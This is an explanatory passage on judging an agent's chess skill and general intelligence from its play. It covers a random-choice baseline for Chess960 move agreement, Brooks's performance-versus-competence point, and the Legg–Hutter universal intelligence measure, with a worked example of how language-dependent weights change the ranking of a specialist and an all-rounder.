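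Even without memorised openings, the first few moves take little skill. In Chess960 starting positions, the network trained by Mészáros and colleagues chose one of Stockfish's ten best moves 89 per cent of the time. But there are at most 20 or so legal first moves, and neither the network nor Stockfish ever moved a pawn just one square, which left about 12. Choosing among those at random would have scored 83 per cent.

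White offers the knight on move ten, just as players start to run out of memorised moves. If the offer belongs to a known opening, White could be a beginner who learned it from a video, and Omar should wait to see what White does once Black plays something unusual. If the position is new, the offer is White's own decision and is better evidence of White's skill, whether good or bad.

### From one game to general intelligence

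Even if White turns out to be brilliant at chess, this shows only skill at one game. The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that when a person does one intellectually demanding task, we can expect them to manage many others, but that a machine may lack this wider ability.

The difference comes from what else we know about the agent. Every human chess master can also hold a conversation, find the way home and learn a new card game, so an observer who knows that White is human can expect these abilities before the game starts, whereas Stockfish has none of them. Within a single skill, people seem to generalise sensibly. Mercier (2026) found that participants accurately predicted how well another person would do at arithmetic, which fits research suggesting that people use past accuracy and task difficulty roughly in line with Bayes' rule. Someone's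 arithmetic performance is a much safer guide to how they will do at more arithmetic than to how they will do at everything else.

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of the wider ability. They define intelligence much as we have, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For an agent π, the measure is

Υ(π) = the sum over every computable environment μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

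An environment is any task that a program could run and that gives the agent rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure that Armstrong and Mindermann applied to explanations. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple tasks count most.

As with explanations, the lengths depend on the programming language, so the weights do too. The table compares a chess specialist with an all-rounder on three tasks, using unrealistically short programs.

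| Task | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward | Weight in language A | Weight in language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Mazes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bargaining | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Weighted total | | | Specialist 0.19, all-rounder 0.44 | Specialist 0.49, all-rounder 0.44 |

The all-rounder scores as more intelligent in language A and the specialist does in language B, although neither agent has changed. In any ordinary language, describing the rules of chess would take at least hundreds of bits, so even playing perfectly would add almost nothing to an agent's score. This fits the idea that skill at one game is weak evidence of general intelligence. But almost every task that people find interesting would also add very little to the score, which makes the measure hard to use for comparing real agents.

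Nobody can calculate the full score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute K for all of them. But an observer can choose a list of tasks, give each one a weight, and test the agent on each several times. Since no reward is below zero, the weighted total from these tasks is a lower bound on the full score, apart from sampling error. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, which also gives an upper bound. If the tested tasks have a combined weight of 0.3 and the agent earns 0.25 from them, its full score is between 0.25 and 0.95. The upper bound applies only to the agent's performance. Its capability could be higher if it missed the other 0.05 because it misunderstood one of the tasks.
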